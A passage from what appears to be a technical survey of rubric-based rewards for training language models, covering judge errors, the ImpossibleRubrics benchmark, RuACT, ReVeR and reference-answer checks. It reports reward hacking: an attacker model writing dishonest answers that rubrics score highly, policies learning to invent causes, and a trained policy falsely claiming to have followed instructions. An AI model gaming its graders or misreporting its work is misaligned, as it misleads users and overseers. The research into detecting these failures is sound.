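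Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of replies, independently of one another, on a criterion that none of them meets. A group of eight then contains at least one false pass with probability $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, and exactly one with probability 28%. When there is exactly one and the replies tie on everything else, the passed reply gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, whatever the criterion's weight. In the remaining 66% of groups, every reply fails and the criterion has no effect. The criterion therefore never rewards honesty, and in about a third of groups it can count against an honest reply.

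The same sensitivity lets GRPO learn from rare successes. If 5% of replies asked for the baby's age and the judge credited only those, the numbers would be the same, and the policy would learn the useful habit of asking.

False credit for an unsatisfiable criterion is unlikely to be random, because a reply that confidently names a cause looks more like what the criterion describes. Suppose 10% of replies invent a cause and the judge credits half of them. The false-credit rate is still 5%, but all the credit now goes to replies that invent a cause. If the criterion has a fifth of the rubric's weight and $\beta=0.1$, the share of invented causes rises from 10% to 23% under the formula for the best possible policy. About 12% of replies would then receive false credit, and 63% of groups would contain at least one.

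A weak judge may make such errors far more often. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The policy only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion in question and leave the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits. The results show that a response can often earn credit by staying close to the topic, but they aren't false-credit rates for ordinary responses, because the test used only responses that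 had already earned credit. Fan and Yoon also found that removing one wrong credit can reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether language models write rubrics that reward dishonesty when a question has no honest answer of the kind requested. Their benchmark has 169 such tasks. Each has a closed packet of documents, which is the only evidence an answer may use, and a question that presses for a firm conclusion. The tasks fall into six types:

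- contradictory sources (41)
- apparent support that other evidence undercuts (27)
- insufficient evidence (26)
- a claim for which the packet has no citation (25)
- a false premise (25)
- a request for a complete list that nobody could know to be complete (25)

Each task has a hidden certificate that states why the requested conclusion doesn't follow, what an honest answer must include and which claims it can't make. The certificate has to rule out overconfidence in both directions. For a question about vitamin D and mortality, a flat "no" counted as honest under an early certificate, although the evidence was too weak to show no effect. Qin and colleagues corrected the certificate so that this answer would fail.

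The test has four steps:

1. A rubric generator reads the question and the packet, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest answer.
4. An oracle, also Claude Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

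The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest answer. Here the attacks only test the rubrics, but a developer could also use the attacker's answers to repair them.

One task asks for a single, definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence packet contains no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so no one can derive a probability from it. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty and 20 for giving 0.0% as the probability of prevention, but only 5 for using nothing but the supplied evidence. An honest answer based only on that evidence has to express uncertainty, so two of the criteria conflict, and the rubric also demands a probability that the evidence can't support.

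The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the packet supports no estimate, scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, and several of the rubric's rules favoured the attacker, which helps explain the gap. The rubric treated a lack of trials as a probability of zero. Under its rules, a refusal could also earn none of the 30 points for stating a percentage without uncertainty, and at most part of the 55 points for the figures and their justification.

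The table shows how often the attacker exploited each generator's rubrics. Rates on the harder set are high by design, because it consists of 45 tasks on which at least two of three reference generators had produced exploitable rubrics.

| Source of the rubric | Harder set | 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 10% |
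| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisiveness | 64% | – |
| Rubric based on the certificate | 0% | – |

On the harder set, seven of the eleven generators did worse than a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria may show the attacker exactly which false claim to make. The zero for certificate-based rubrics is less impressive than it looks, because the oracle judged the answers against the same certificates.

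Most of the failures came from two types of task. For the three older Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), the attacker exploited 52% to 60% of rubrics when the evidence was insufficient, 16% to 24% when sources contradicted one another, and none when the question had a false premise. Chance also played a large part. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task in the harder set, the attacker exploited some but not all of them in 27 of the 45 tasks.

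A general instruction to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat. On the harder set, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks the answers against the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept the same 45 rubrics, attack answers and scores. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 may have been lenient, since the other two models each flagged all 15 answers it flagged, and others. But all three used the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answers were dishonest.

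The attacker's instructions also make the test harsher than ordinary sampling. In a small experiment without an attacker, Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 harder tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge chose the best using a rubric from Opus. Five tasks had no honest answer to choose from, and the top-scoring answer was honest on the other 13. Choosing by rubric gave a dishonest answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for choosing at random. Training optimizes against a rubric much harder than choosing among five answers does, and Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rubrics.

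### Criteria the policy has not reached

When a criterion is sound but the policy keeps failing it, the remedy is to teach the policy the missing behaviour. *RuACT* proposes a way to do this, along with a method for saturated criteria. It calls a criterion "unreachable" when all the sampled responses fail it, even if the policy could easily learn to meet it.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with groups of eight responses, 25.19% of the criteria they observed were unreachable and 35.69% were saturated. Three quarters of the groups contained both kinds. The share of groups with at least one unreachable criterion stayed at about 84% throughout training.

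Sampling more responses recovered few of them. When the untrained model generated 32 new responses, at least one met the criterion in 17% of cases, and with 64 responses this rose to 21%. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses would appear at least once in 64 samples 47% of the time, so most of these behaviours must be rarer than that or absent.

For 100 unreachable criteria, ordinary prompting produced a passing response 1.13% of the time. General instructions raised this to 3.38%, while adding the criterion to the prompt raised it to 91.25%.

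This shows that the model can produce responses that the judge will pass, but not that the criteria are sound. A model told to state the cause of the baby's fever would probably name one, and a model told to list eight causes would list them. The experiment therefore separates behaviours the model can produce from those it can't, whether or not the criteria are sound.

*RuACT* uses this effect to teach the policy. It adds the highest-weighted unreachable criteria, at most three, to the prompt, and a frozen copy of the policy writes a guided response. If the guided response scores higher on the full rubric than all eight ordinary responses, the frozen copy becomes a teacher. With the extra criteria still in its prompt, it reads the best ordinary response and computes probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's, without showing the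 policy the criteria.

The comparison with ordinary responses is meant to prevent the policy from satisfying one criterion at the expense of others. Only 44.86% of guided responses passed, partly because each had to beat the best of eight ordinary responses. A guided response of ordinary quality would do so about 11% of the time, so the criteria usually helped. Without the comparison, a policy trained with the teacher alone scored 37.5% on HealthBench instead of 38.6%.

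For saturated criteria, a second model proposes narrower "child" criteria based on the prompt and the original criterion. *RuACT* keeps up to three on which the current responses differ. Half of the original criterion's weight goes to its children, so the contribution to response $i$'s reward is

$$\frac{w_j}{Z}\left[\frac{1}{2}s_{ij}+\frac{1}{2m_j}\sum_{k=1}^{m_j}s_{ijk}\right],$$

where $w_j$ is the original weight, $Z$ the total positive weight, $m_j$ the number of children, and $s_{ij}$ and $s_{ijk}$ the verdicts on the original criterion and child $k$. Suppose the urgent-care criterion, worth 5 of 10 points, has two children, about breathing difficulty and about unusual drowsiness. A reply that meets the original and one child earns 3.75 points. Because the original keeps half its weight, a later reply that omits the urgent-care advice still loses points.

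The children raised agreement between the rewards and an independent judge's quality rankings from 57.74% to 60.77%, counting tied rewards as half right. When the researchers shuffled the children as a control, the rewards separated slightly more pairs of responses, but agreement fell to 53.62%.

Some of the new separation may also be judge noise. In one example, all eight responses correctly explained that abdominal muscles help people breathe out. One child criterion was about a deep muscle that raises pressure in the abdomen. Two responses said in almost the same words that this muscle contracts to increase abdominal pressure, but the judge passed one and failed the other.

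The table shows how Qwen3-4B performed after 200 training steps, as percentages. The medical and science columns use held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. ResearchQA is a separate set of questions taken from survey articles.

| Training | Medical | HealthBench | Science | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 35.5 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 53.6 | 37.6 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 56.5 |
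| GRPO with reweighted criteria | 55.3 | 38.5 | 70.3 | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Teacher only | 55.2 | 38.6 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Child criteria only | 55.5 | 38.8 | 70.5 | 64.6 | 57.3 |
| Both | 56.3 | 40.1 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 59.1 |

Almost half of the combined method's lead over GRPO comes from ResearchQA, where it gained 4.6 points, while the teacher alone gained 1.3 and the child criteria alone lost 0.2. Each method had only one random seed, so some of that gain may be luck. A second evaluation judge found the same pattern, but it graded the same responses, so it couldn't rule out luck. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the combined method averaged 47.2, against 47.0 for the child criteria alone and 45.0 for GRPO. A simpler method, which skips groups whose total scores are all equal, also came close on the two medical benchmarks, averaging 47.8 against 48.2 for *RuACT*.

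The policy learned to meet more of the criteria it had been failing. The researchers followed 931 initially unreachable criteria and counted one as recovered if any of eight unguided responses met it. The recovery rate was 35.02% after GRPO, 38.78% with the teacher alone and 42.86% with both parts. The researchers did not separate the remaining criteria that were merely hard from those that were faulty.

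A recovered criterion also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one case, a patient has a rare disorder that prevents the body from removing ammonia, and his urine contains far too much orotic acid. The untrained model got the diagnosis wrong in all eight responses, but after training with *RuACT*, it got both the diagnosis and the inheritance pattern right in all eight. However, the response the researchers selected, which met all ten criteria, recommends giving the patient more orotic acid.

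### What does a failed reference show?

Some developers use reference answers to filter criteria. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, requires every criterion to be verifiable against a reference document. A criterion that the reference answer fails is more likely to be flawed if the reference is good.

Suppose a fifth of the criteria in a rubric are faulty, and a strong reference answer fails 90% of the faulty criteria and 10% of the sound ones. A criterion that it fails then has a 69% chance of being faulty. If a weaker reference also fails 90% of the faulty criteria but fails 40% of the sound ones, the chance drops to 36%, and a developer who deleted every failed criterion would mostly be deleting sound ones. The policy would then lose the chance to learn the requirements that the reference overlooked.

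References can also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared spreadsheet solutions from three families of models and repaired rubrics when the solutions suggested a fault. This changed 20 rubrics that a check with a single solution had accepted. Reviewing agents examined 19 of the changes and judged 11 to be improvements, four mistakes and four neutral. They also concluded that the benchmark's own reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. The comparison had singled out tasks where something seemed wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate how often references are wrong in general.

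Agreement between models doesn't prove that a criterion is faulty either. One of the mistaken repairs changed a rubric to accept an error that all three models had made. If two strong, independent references both failed a criterion in the earlier example, the chance that it was faulty would rise from 69% to 95%. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so a second failure could add much less evidence.

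Even some of the honest answers in *ImpossibleRubrics* have flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the 45 it checked, and the researchers confirmed that all three were inconsistent with the certificates. One omitted required cautions about a small study, another attributed a figure to the wrong organisation, and the third left out a required number.

A correct reference can also fail because it takes a different route from the one the criterion describes. In *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, the criterion writer checks whether a response could answer the central question in another valid way and still fail. If so, the writer should drop the criterion, reduce its weight or reword it to accept any valid route. The opposite mistake is to treat the reference's route as the only correct one. In a spreadsheet task from Hasanbeig and colleagues, the user wanted formulas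 instead of typed-in values where appropriate. One solution replaced a typed-in 0.053 with a link to another cell containing the same value, and the benchmark's program counted this as an error because the reference had left the cell unchanged.

If an honest, correct reference meets a criterion, and the judge has read it properly, then an honest answer can meet that criterion. If the reference meets every criterion, the criteria are also compatible with each other. A failure would leave both points uncertain. But a pass doesn't show that the task needs the criterion, because an expert might list eight causes of fever even when the task doesn't require that many.

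## How is a rubric grounded before training?

Developers can support a criterion with something outside the policy's responses, such as a reference answer, the task itself, source documents or human judgement. Each supports a different claim about the criterion, so a criterion can be well supported in one respect and faulty in another.

| Criterion tied to | What a successful tie establishes | What can still go wrong |
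|---|---|---|
| The task | The prompt, or this kind of task, calls for it | No honest answer may be able to meet it |
| A source document | The document supports the facts in it | The task may not need those facts, or the document may be wrong |
| A reference answer | At least one answer meets it | The task may not need it, and the rubric may ignore what a better answer adds |
| Human judgement | A person considers it fair, or it agrees with a person's preference | People disagree, make mistakes and can review only so many criteria |

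On the fever prompt, for example, a medical article could support the criterion about eight possible causes without making that criterion relevant. The parent wants to know the cause, but that doesn't make an honest diagnosis possible.

### Deriving criteria from the task

A rubric writer who never sees any responses can't reward accidental differences between them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* applies this idea in ReVeR, a reward model that combines a rubric generator with a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The generator reads only the prompt. It reasons about what the user wants and how a response could look relevant but still fail, and then writes the criteria. Under its instructions, it must drop or generalise any criterion that fails one of five tests:

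1. **Grounding:** a competent evaluator could derive the criterion from the prompt, its context or the type of task.
2. **Generality:** several substantively different good answers could meet it.
3. **Counterfactual validity:** it would still be useful for grading responses that nobody has seen yet.
4. **Discriminative value:** it describes a real success or failure, not a generic quality that is unlikely to affect the grade.
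5. **Minimality:** it is necessary, distinct from the other criteria and as narrow as is useful.

The criterion requiring a list of eight causes fails the grounding test, and it also fails the generality test if the judge accepts only one particular list. The criterion requiring a diagnosis is harder to catch because it might pass the grounding test, since the parent wants to know the cause. It should fail the generality test, but only if the generator detects that no good reply could meet it. The generator applies all five tests to its own criteria without a response to try those criteria on.

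The paper's main objection to comparing responses is that this can miss requirements that all of them meet or all of them violate. If a prompt asks for a reply in Spanish and both sampled responses are in Spanish, comparing them gives no reason to write a criterion about language, so a later response in English would lose no points. The objection is weaker against methods that start with a rubric based on the prompt and use comparisons only to add to it, as *Chasing the Tail* does.

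A test of the generator compared its criteria with rubrics that experts had written from the prompt alone, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of expert criteria that the generator found with the share of its own criteria that matched. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on instruction-following prompts. The better of two generators trained on comparisons between responses scored 23.6 and 34.9. The generators also differed in size and training, so the comparisons can't account for the whole gap.

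The reinforcement learning that made ReVeR's criteria less specific to the prompt gives better evidence. It rewarded rubrics that ranked pairs of responses correctly, but the generator's accuracy on the pairs hardly changed (52.7% to 52.3% on chat and 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following), and its F1 scores fell to 27.0 and 38.1. Because ties earned no reward, the generator shifted from yes-or-no rules to qualities that the judge scores from 0 to 100, which rarely produce ties.

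The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reward models and tested it on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. Before training, it met every constraint on 72.1% of prompts. GRPO raised this to 76.0% with ReVeR but lowered it to 63.4% with Rubric-ARM, one of the comparison-based models. After training with Rubric-ARM, 56 of the policy's 541 responses ended by claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The origin of the rubrics can't fully explain this, because the policy trained with the other comparison-based model made such a claim only once.

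People can also derive criteria from the task. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written training data. Its rubric authors write criteria for the user's restated intent, a second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The training set has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each.

After training on about 900 of these prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out prompts, up from 57.9%. Its score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with rubrics by other authors, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. These are good results for so few prompts, though they come from a single run. The researchers didn't train on literal rubrics for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from writing rubrics from intent.

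### Giving the judge evidence

A well-grounded criterion still needs a judge that can apply it. In one of ReVeR's test cases, the user asks for a college recommendation with at least 15 uses of the letter p. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote this requirement as a criterion. One response contained 16 p's and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a short program and chose the correct response in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge relied on reading and chose the wrong one in all six.

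For factual questions, a document can serve as the evidence. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), "rubric-grounded" means that the judge is given source material that the policy never sees. The material could be a passage, a worked solution, a code repository or a patient's chart.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B turned a collection of scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 responses to each question without access to the passage. A smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, read the passage, the rubric and each response, and awarded full or partial credit on every criterion. GRPO used the share of the total weight that each response earned as the reward.

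| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions with rubrics | 26.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

A model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents scored 41.8% on the held-out rubrics. The policy scored 71.7%, but the judge that graded this test had also supplied the training rewards. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't rule out reward hacking specific to that judge. The science benchmarks avoid this problem because they have fixed answers. However, the original model did no better on either benchmark than guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from using existing knowledge more effectively.

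All of these figures come from one training run. The experiment also had no comparison with a judge that had the rubric but not the passage, so it doesn't measure how much the hidden source helped.

In principle, the passage addresses errors that splitting a grade into criteria can't fix. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total score falls by a factor of

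$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective number of criteria is 10 for ten equally weighted criteria, but only 2.8 for the fever rubric, whose weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1. Consistent errors, such as believing a plausible falsehood, don't average out, but a judge with the passage may catch them.

Hiding the source from the policy also creates a risk of rewarding guesses. If a question asks how efficient a modified reactor was, and only one report contains the figure, the policy can't know the answer, and whichever response happens to guess it gets a higher reward. Bhattarai and colleagues told the question writer to make questions and rubrics self-contained, but the automatic checks covered only form, such as missing fields and negative weights.

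### Writing criteria from a source or reference

In *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a document and writes a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checks that the question makes sense without the document and doesn't give away the answer, and that the answer is faithful to the document. Further checks cover the rubric's format, coverage and weights. The pipeline produced 101,847 questions, each with about 11 criteria.

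Writing all three parts together should keep them consistent, but the paper doesn't describe having a judge grade the reference answer against the rubric. The criteria can also reflect the document's emphasis. In one medical example, the rubric awards 10 points for identifying the herpes virus involved and deducts 10 for omitting a distinction between two amino acids.

To test these rubrics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four rewards. The last column shows their seven-benchmark average recalculated without IFEval.

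| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.20 |
| Rubric for each question (ARES) | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.32 |

The ARES rubrics had the best average, but their lead over the general rubric came entirely from IFEval. On HealthBench, they did worse than a judge with no rubric. Tying criteria to a document therefore didn't improve medical answers by that benchmark's standards, even though about 14,000 of the questions were medical.

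Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that a language model wrote with and without a reference answer. On HealthBench, the policy trained on the reference-based rubrics did better. A reference answer can supply facts that the rubric writer lacks, but the writer may also mistake incidental details of that answer for requirements.

*QUBRIC* goes further and puts the facts into the criterion. A criterion that asks for "a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" is what the paper calls presupposing, because the judge has to know the science. A constitutive criterion says that the response must attribute the expansion to hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to look for that explanation. In the paper's tests, judges agreed with a reference judge more often on constitutive criteria (average kappa 0.72) than on presupposing ones (0.61). Only 59 of the 5,386 criteria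 were presupposing, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The facts come from answers by four teacher models. QUBRIC selects one or two key points from these answers and rewrites the prompt until those points form its only valid core answer. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, the trained policy scored 76.5, compared with 73.6 when the rewriting didn't use key points. The method relies heavily on the teachers, so if they share a mistake, a judge that applies the criterion correctly will reward it.

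ReVeR's instructions forbid putting a specific answer in the rubric unless the prompt supplies the facts. ReVeR and QUBRIC differ on this partly because they use different kinds of prompt. QUBRIC narrows a question until it has one core answer, so putting that answer in the rubric should exclude few good responses. ReVeR leaves the question open, so a checklist taken from one answer could penalise many others that are equally good.

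The financial benchmark *FinProBench* draws its criteria from 1,723 professional documents across 57 occupations instead of from a single answer. A model extracted the qualities that appeared in at least 60% of the documents it analysed for each occupation. For 30 occupations with familiar kinds of document, the resulting rubrics covered 90.7% of the standards found in other documents of the same type, while rubrics written from the prompt alone covered 89.2%. For 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%.

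Real documents therefore seem most useful when the rubric writer doesn't already know the conventions. But no practitioners checked the standards, and a particular task may not need every common convention.

For each task, FinProBench adds criteria based on a particular professional's document. The criteria must be verifiable against this document and must together distinguish it from degraded or model-written versions. This at least tests whether the criteria favor the better version, because the researchers know which one they made worse. Even so, FinProBench calls it "close to tautological" for the human document to win under a rubric built from it.

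### Checking the rubric against the reference

Whatever the source of the criteria, a developer with a trusted reference answer can test them directly before training:

1. Have a judge grade the reference on every criterion and quote its evidence.
2. Keep the positive criteria that the reference meets and the penalties that it avoids.
3. Drop or repair the positive criteria that it fails and the penalties that it triggers.
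4. Grade the reference again on any repaired criteria.

Suppose the reference reply to the parent gives urgent-care advice, asks for the baby's age and suggests taking the baby's temperature, but doesn't name a cause. The check would drop the criterion that requires one. If the judge counts a temperature reading as "a test the baby does not need", the check would also show that the penalty is worded too vaguely, and the developer could limit it to laboratory tests and scans.

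The check can reject sound rubrics if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails a share $\epsilon$ of met criteria, and its errors are independent, a sound rubric of $n$ criteria passes on every criterion with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

| Share of met criteria wrongly failed | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 30 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
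| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound criteria, a developer who discards every rubric with a failure would lose 64% of the sound 20-item rubrics. Removing only the failed criteria would lose just one sound criterion per rubric on average. Taking the majority verdict of three judges with independent errors would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.7%, and 86% of sound 20-item rubrics would then pass without a failure. Asking the same judge three times would help less, because it tends to repeat its misreadings.

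Real error rates can be far higher than 5%. *QUBRIC* compared five judges with human labels on 100 verdicts. It doesn't report how many of the criteria were met, but the kappa values for all five judges are consistent with 42. The table uses that figure to convert the judges' error counts into rates. It also shows what would happen to a rubric with 16 sound criteria that the reference meets and 4 faulty ones that it fails.

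| Judge | Met criteria wrongly failed | Unmet criteria wrongly passed | Sound criteria lost (of 16) | Faulty criteria kept (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 2% | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 2% | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 26% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 28% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43% | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The two strict judges, both Claude models, would remove almost all the faulty criteria, along with 31% to 43% of the sound ones. A lenient judge would keep the sound criteria but miss at least a quarter of the faulty ones. The sample was small and stratified, and the annotators could see the judges' verdicts, so the rates may not apply to ordinary grading. Still, they suggest the choice of judge can matter more than the details of the procedure.

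A judge that misreads a criterion when grading a good reference will probably misread it when grading good responses too. Wrongly failing the reference is therefore still a useful warning if the same judge will supply the training rewards. Rewording the criterion could correct the grading of both, whereas dropping it would remove a real requirement.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* uses a procedure that separates the judge's mistakes from the reference's. The rubric author grades the reference by hand and compares the result with the judge's verdict. If the two differ, the author checks the criterion's wording for ambiguity. In one case, the judge decided that the words "his heart" broke a rule against alliteration in a poem. The author changed the rule to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge's verdict then matched the author's.

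The author also edits the reference so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For positive criteria, the basic check can't detect a judge that passes everything. For the urgent-care criterion, the author could delete the advice from the reference and see whether the judge still gives credit for it.

The hand grading takes experts' time, but the automatic part needs little computation. In ARES, for example, the judge grades eight responses per question in each of three passes through the data, or 24 in all, so grading the reference once would add about 4% to the grading.

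### Does the reference set a ceiling?

A strict check drops every criterion the reference fails, so the reference earns full marks and no response can score higher. If the reference doesn't ask for the baby's age, for example, the check drops the criterion for asking, and a response that does ask gets no credit for it. The objection is that a policy trained on this rubric can learn to match the reference but not to surpass it.

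In the over-optimization model from *Chasing the Tail*, a rubric that gives the top half of responses the same score limits the win rate to 0.75. More generally, if the reference is better than a share $u$ of the original model's responses, and the rubric ranks everything below the reference correctly but ties everything above it, the limit is $(1+u)/2$. This is 0.75 for a reference of median quality and 0.95 for one better than 90% of the original responses. The limit is therefore a minor problem when an expert or a much stronger model wrote the reference, but a serious one when the policy's responses are already about as good.

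A ceiling on the score also doesn't force the policy to copy the reference, since many different replies could meet all the criteria on the fever rubric. The ARES experiment shows how much this freedom can matter. Rewarding similarity to the reference gave the best HealthBench score but only 10.54 on IFEval. Training the model to imitate the reference answers instead gave 35.78 on HealthBench, compared with 41.45 for training on the rubrics. Neither result shows that a policy can surpass its references, because the researchers didn't grade the references on these benchmarks.

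Checking a rubric against several reference answers can raise the standard it sets. A developer could keep a criterion if any one reference meets it, so that the rubric combines the references' strengths. But the check would no longer show that a single answer can meet all the criteria together.

*FinProBench* shows how demanding such a combined standard can be. The professionals' work averaged 73.7 out of 100 under rubrics based on many other documents of the same type. Three AI agents scored slightly lower, between 69.6 and 70.3, although the confidence intervals overlapped. A strict check that removed every criterion a professional's document failed would typically remove about a quarter of the points. Some of those criteria may reflect conventions that the task didn't require, while others may identify real omissions by the professional.

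Another option is to keep the disputed criteria but treat them differently. The reward in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* has separate terms for required criteria, bonuses and penalties:

$$r=\bar{s}_{\text{required}}+\alpha\,\bar{s}_{\text{bonus}}-\beta\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{penalty}}).$$

Each $\bar{s}$ is the share of that group's criteria that the response satisfies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the bonuses and penalties. Criteria that the reference meets could be required, and a sound criterion that it misses could earn a bonus. The researchers set both constants to zero when they trained on their own prompts, so those results don't show how well bonuses work.

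A reference answer can fail a sound criterion as well as an impossible one, so someone would still have to decide which criteria deserve a bonus. On the fever prompt, that decision has to be based on the task, a medical source or a clinician's judgment.

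## How is a changing rubric kept tied to the task?

A developer can test a fixed rubric on a reference answer once, before training starts. This is harder when the rubric keeps changing. In *EvoRubric*, the model may write as many as 40 new criteria each time a prompt comes up, or 480,000 over four passes through 3,000 prompts. Experts could not review that many, so the training procedure has to keep the criteria tied to the task.

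### Why a trained generator needs an anchor

Some methods that update the rubric during training have a fixed outside model write the new criteria, as RARE does with GPT-5.4. That model can write bad criteria, but training doesn't change how it writes them. A rubric generator that learns alongside the policy becomes more likely to write whatever criteria increase its own reward.

Suppose a generator's reward depends only on how widely its rubric spreads the scores, and not on what the parent needs. If the generator earns a reward for an irrelevant criterion, such as the one asking for eight possible causes of fever, it becomes more likely to write criteria about the number of items for other prompts too, whereas a filter that keeps the same criterion affects only one prompt.

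An anchor is a reward or check meant to keep a changing rubric tied to the task. It can be as specific as a physician's rubric for each prompt or as loose as agreement between several rubrics from the same model.

### Staying close to a prepared rubric

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates both a policy and a rubric generator at every training step. The two share one base model but have separate adapters, which are small sets of added weights. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics, which limits the influence of any one rubric.

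The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts:

1. Discrimination is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the four answers.
2. Diversity measures how much the rubric's criteria differ from one another in meaning.
3. Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of the rubric's similarity to a prepared rubric, divided by 10.
4. Constructiveness is the average improvement when the policy revises its answers using the new rubric. The prepared rubric supplies the scores before and after the revision.

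The prepared rubrics are the physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The alignment reward is higher for criteria that resemble them, so a useful criterion that the physicians left out earns little. The constructiveness reward can credit such a criterion if it leads to a better answer. On the fever prompt, a criterion that requires eight causes would probably not raise the answer's score on the physicians' criteria, but one that requires asking the baby's age might.

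The generator can increase its discrimination reward by lowering its positive weights, even if its criteria stay the same. Each answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive weight, with no lower limit. Suppose half the answers incur a 10-point penalty. The penalty contributes a standard deviation of 0.17 if the positive criteria total 30 points, and 1.0 if they total 5.

One of the training rubrics that Ding and colleagues reproduce has a more obvious fault. The task is to briefly summarize the urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling. The rubric offers 32 points for good qualities but deducts 7 for listing signs such as stridor (noisy breathing) and 6 for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. An answer that earned all 32 points but included both would score 19.

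Giving a criterion the wrong sign doesn't reduce the spread it produces or its distance from the other criteria. It may not reduce the similarity rating much either, since the judge rates the whole rubric at once. The constructiveness reward is the most likely to fall, because a policy that follows the rubric might remove the emergency advice and lose points on the physicians' criteria.

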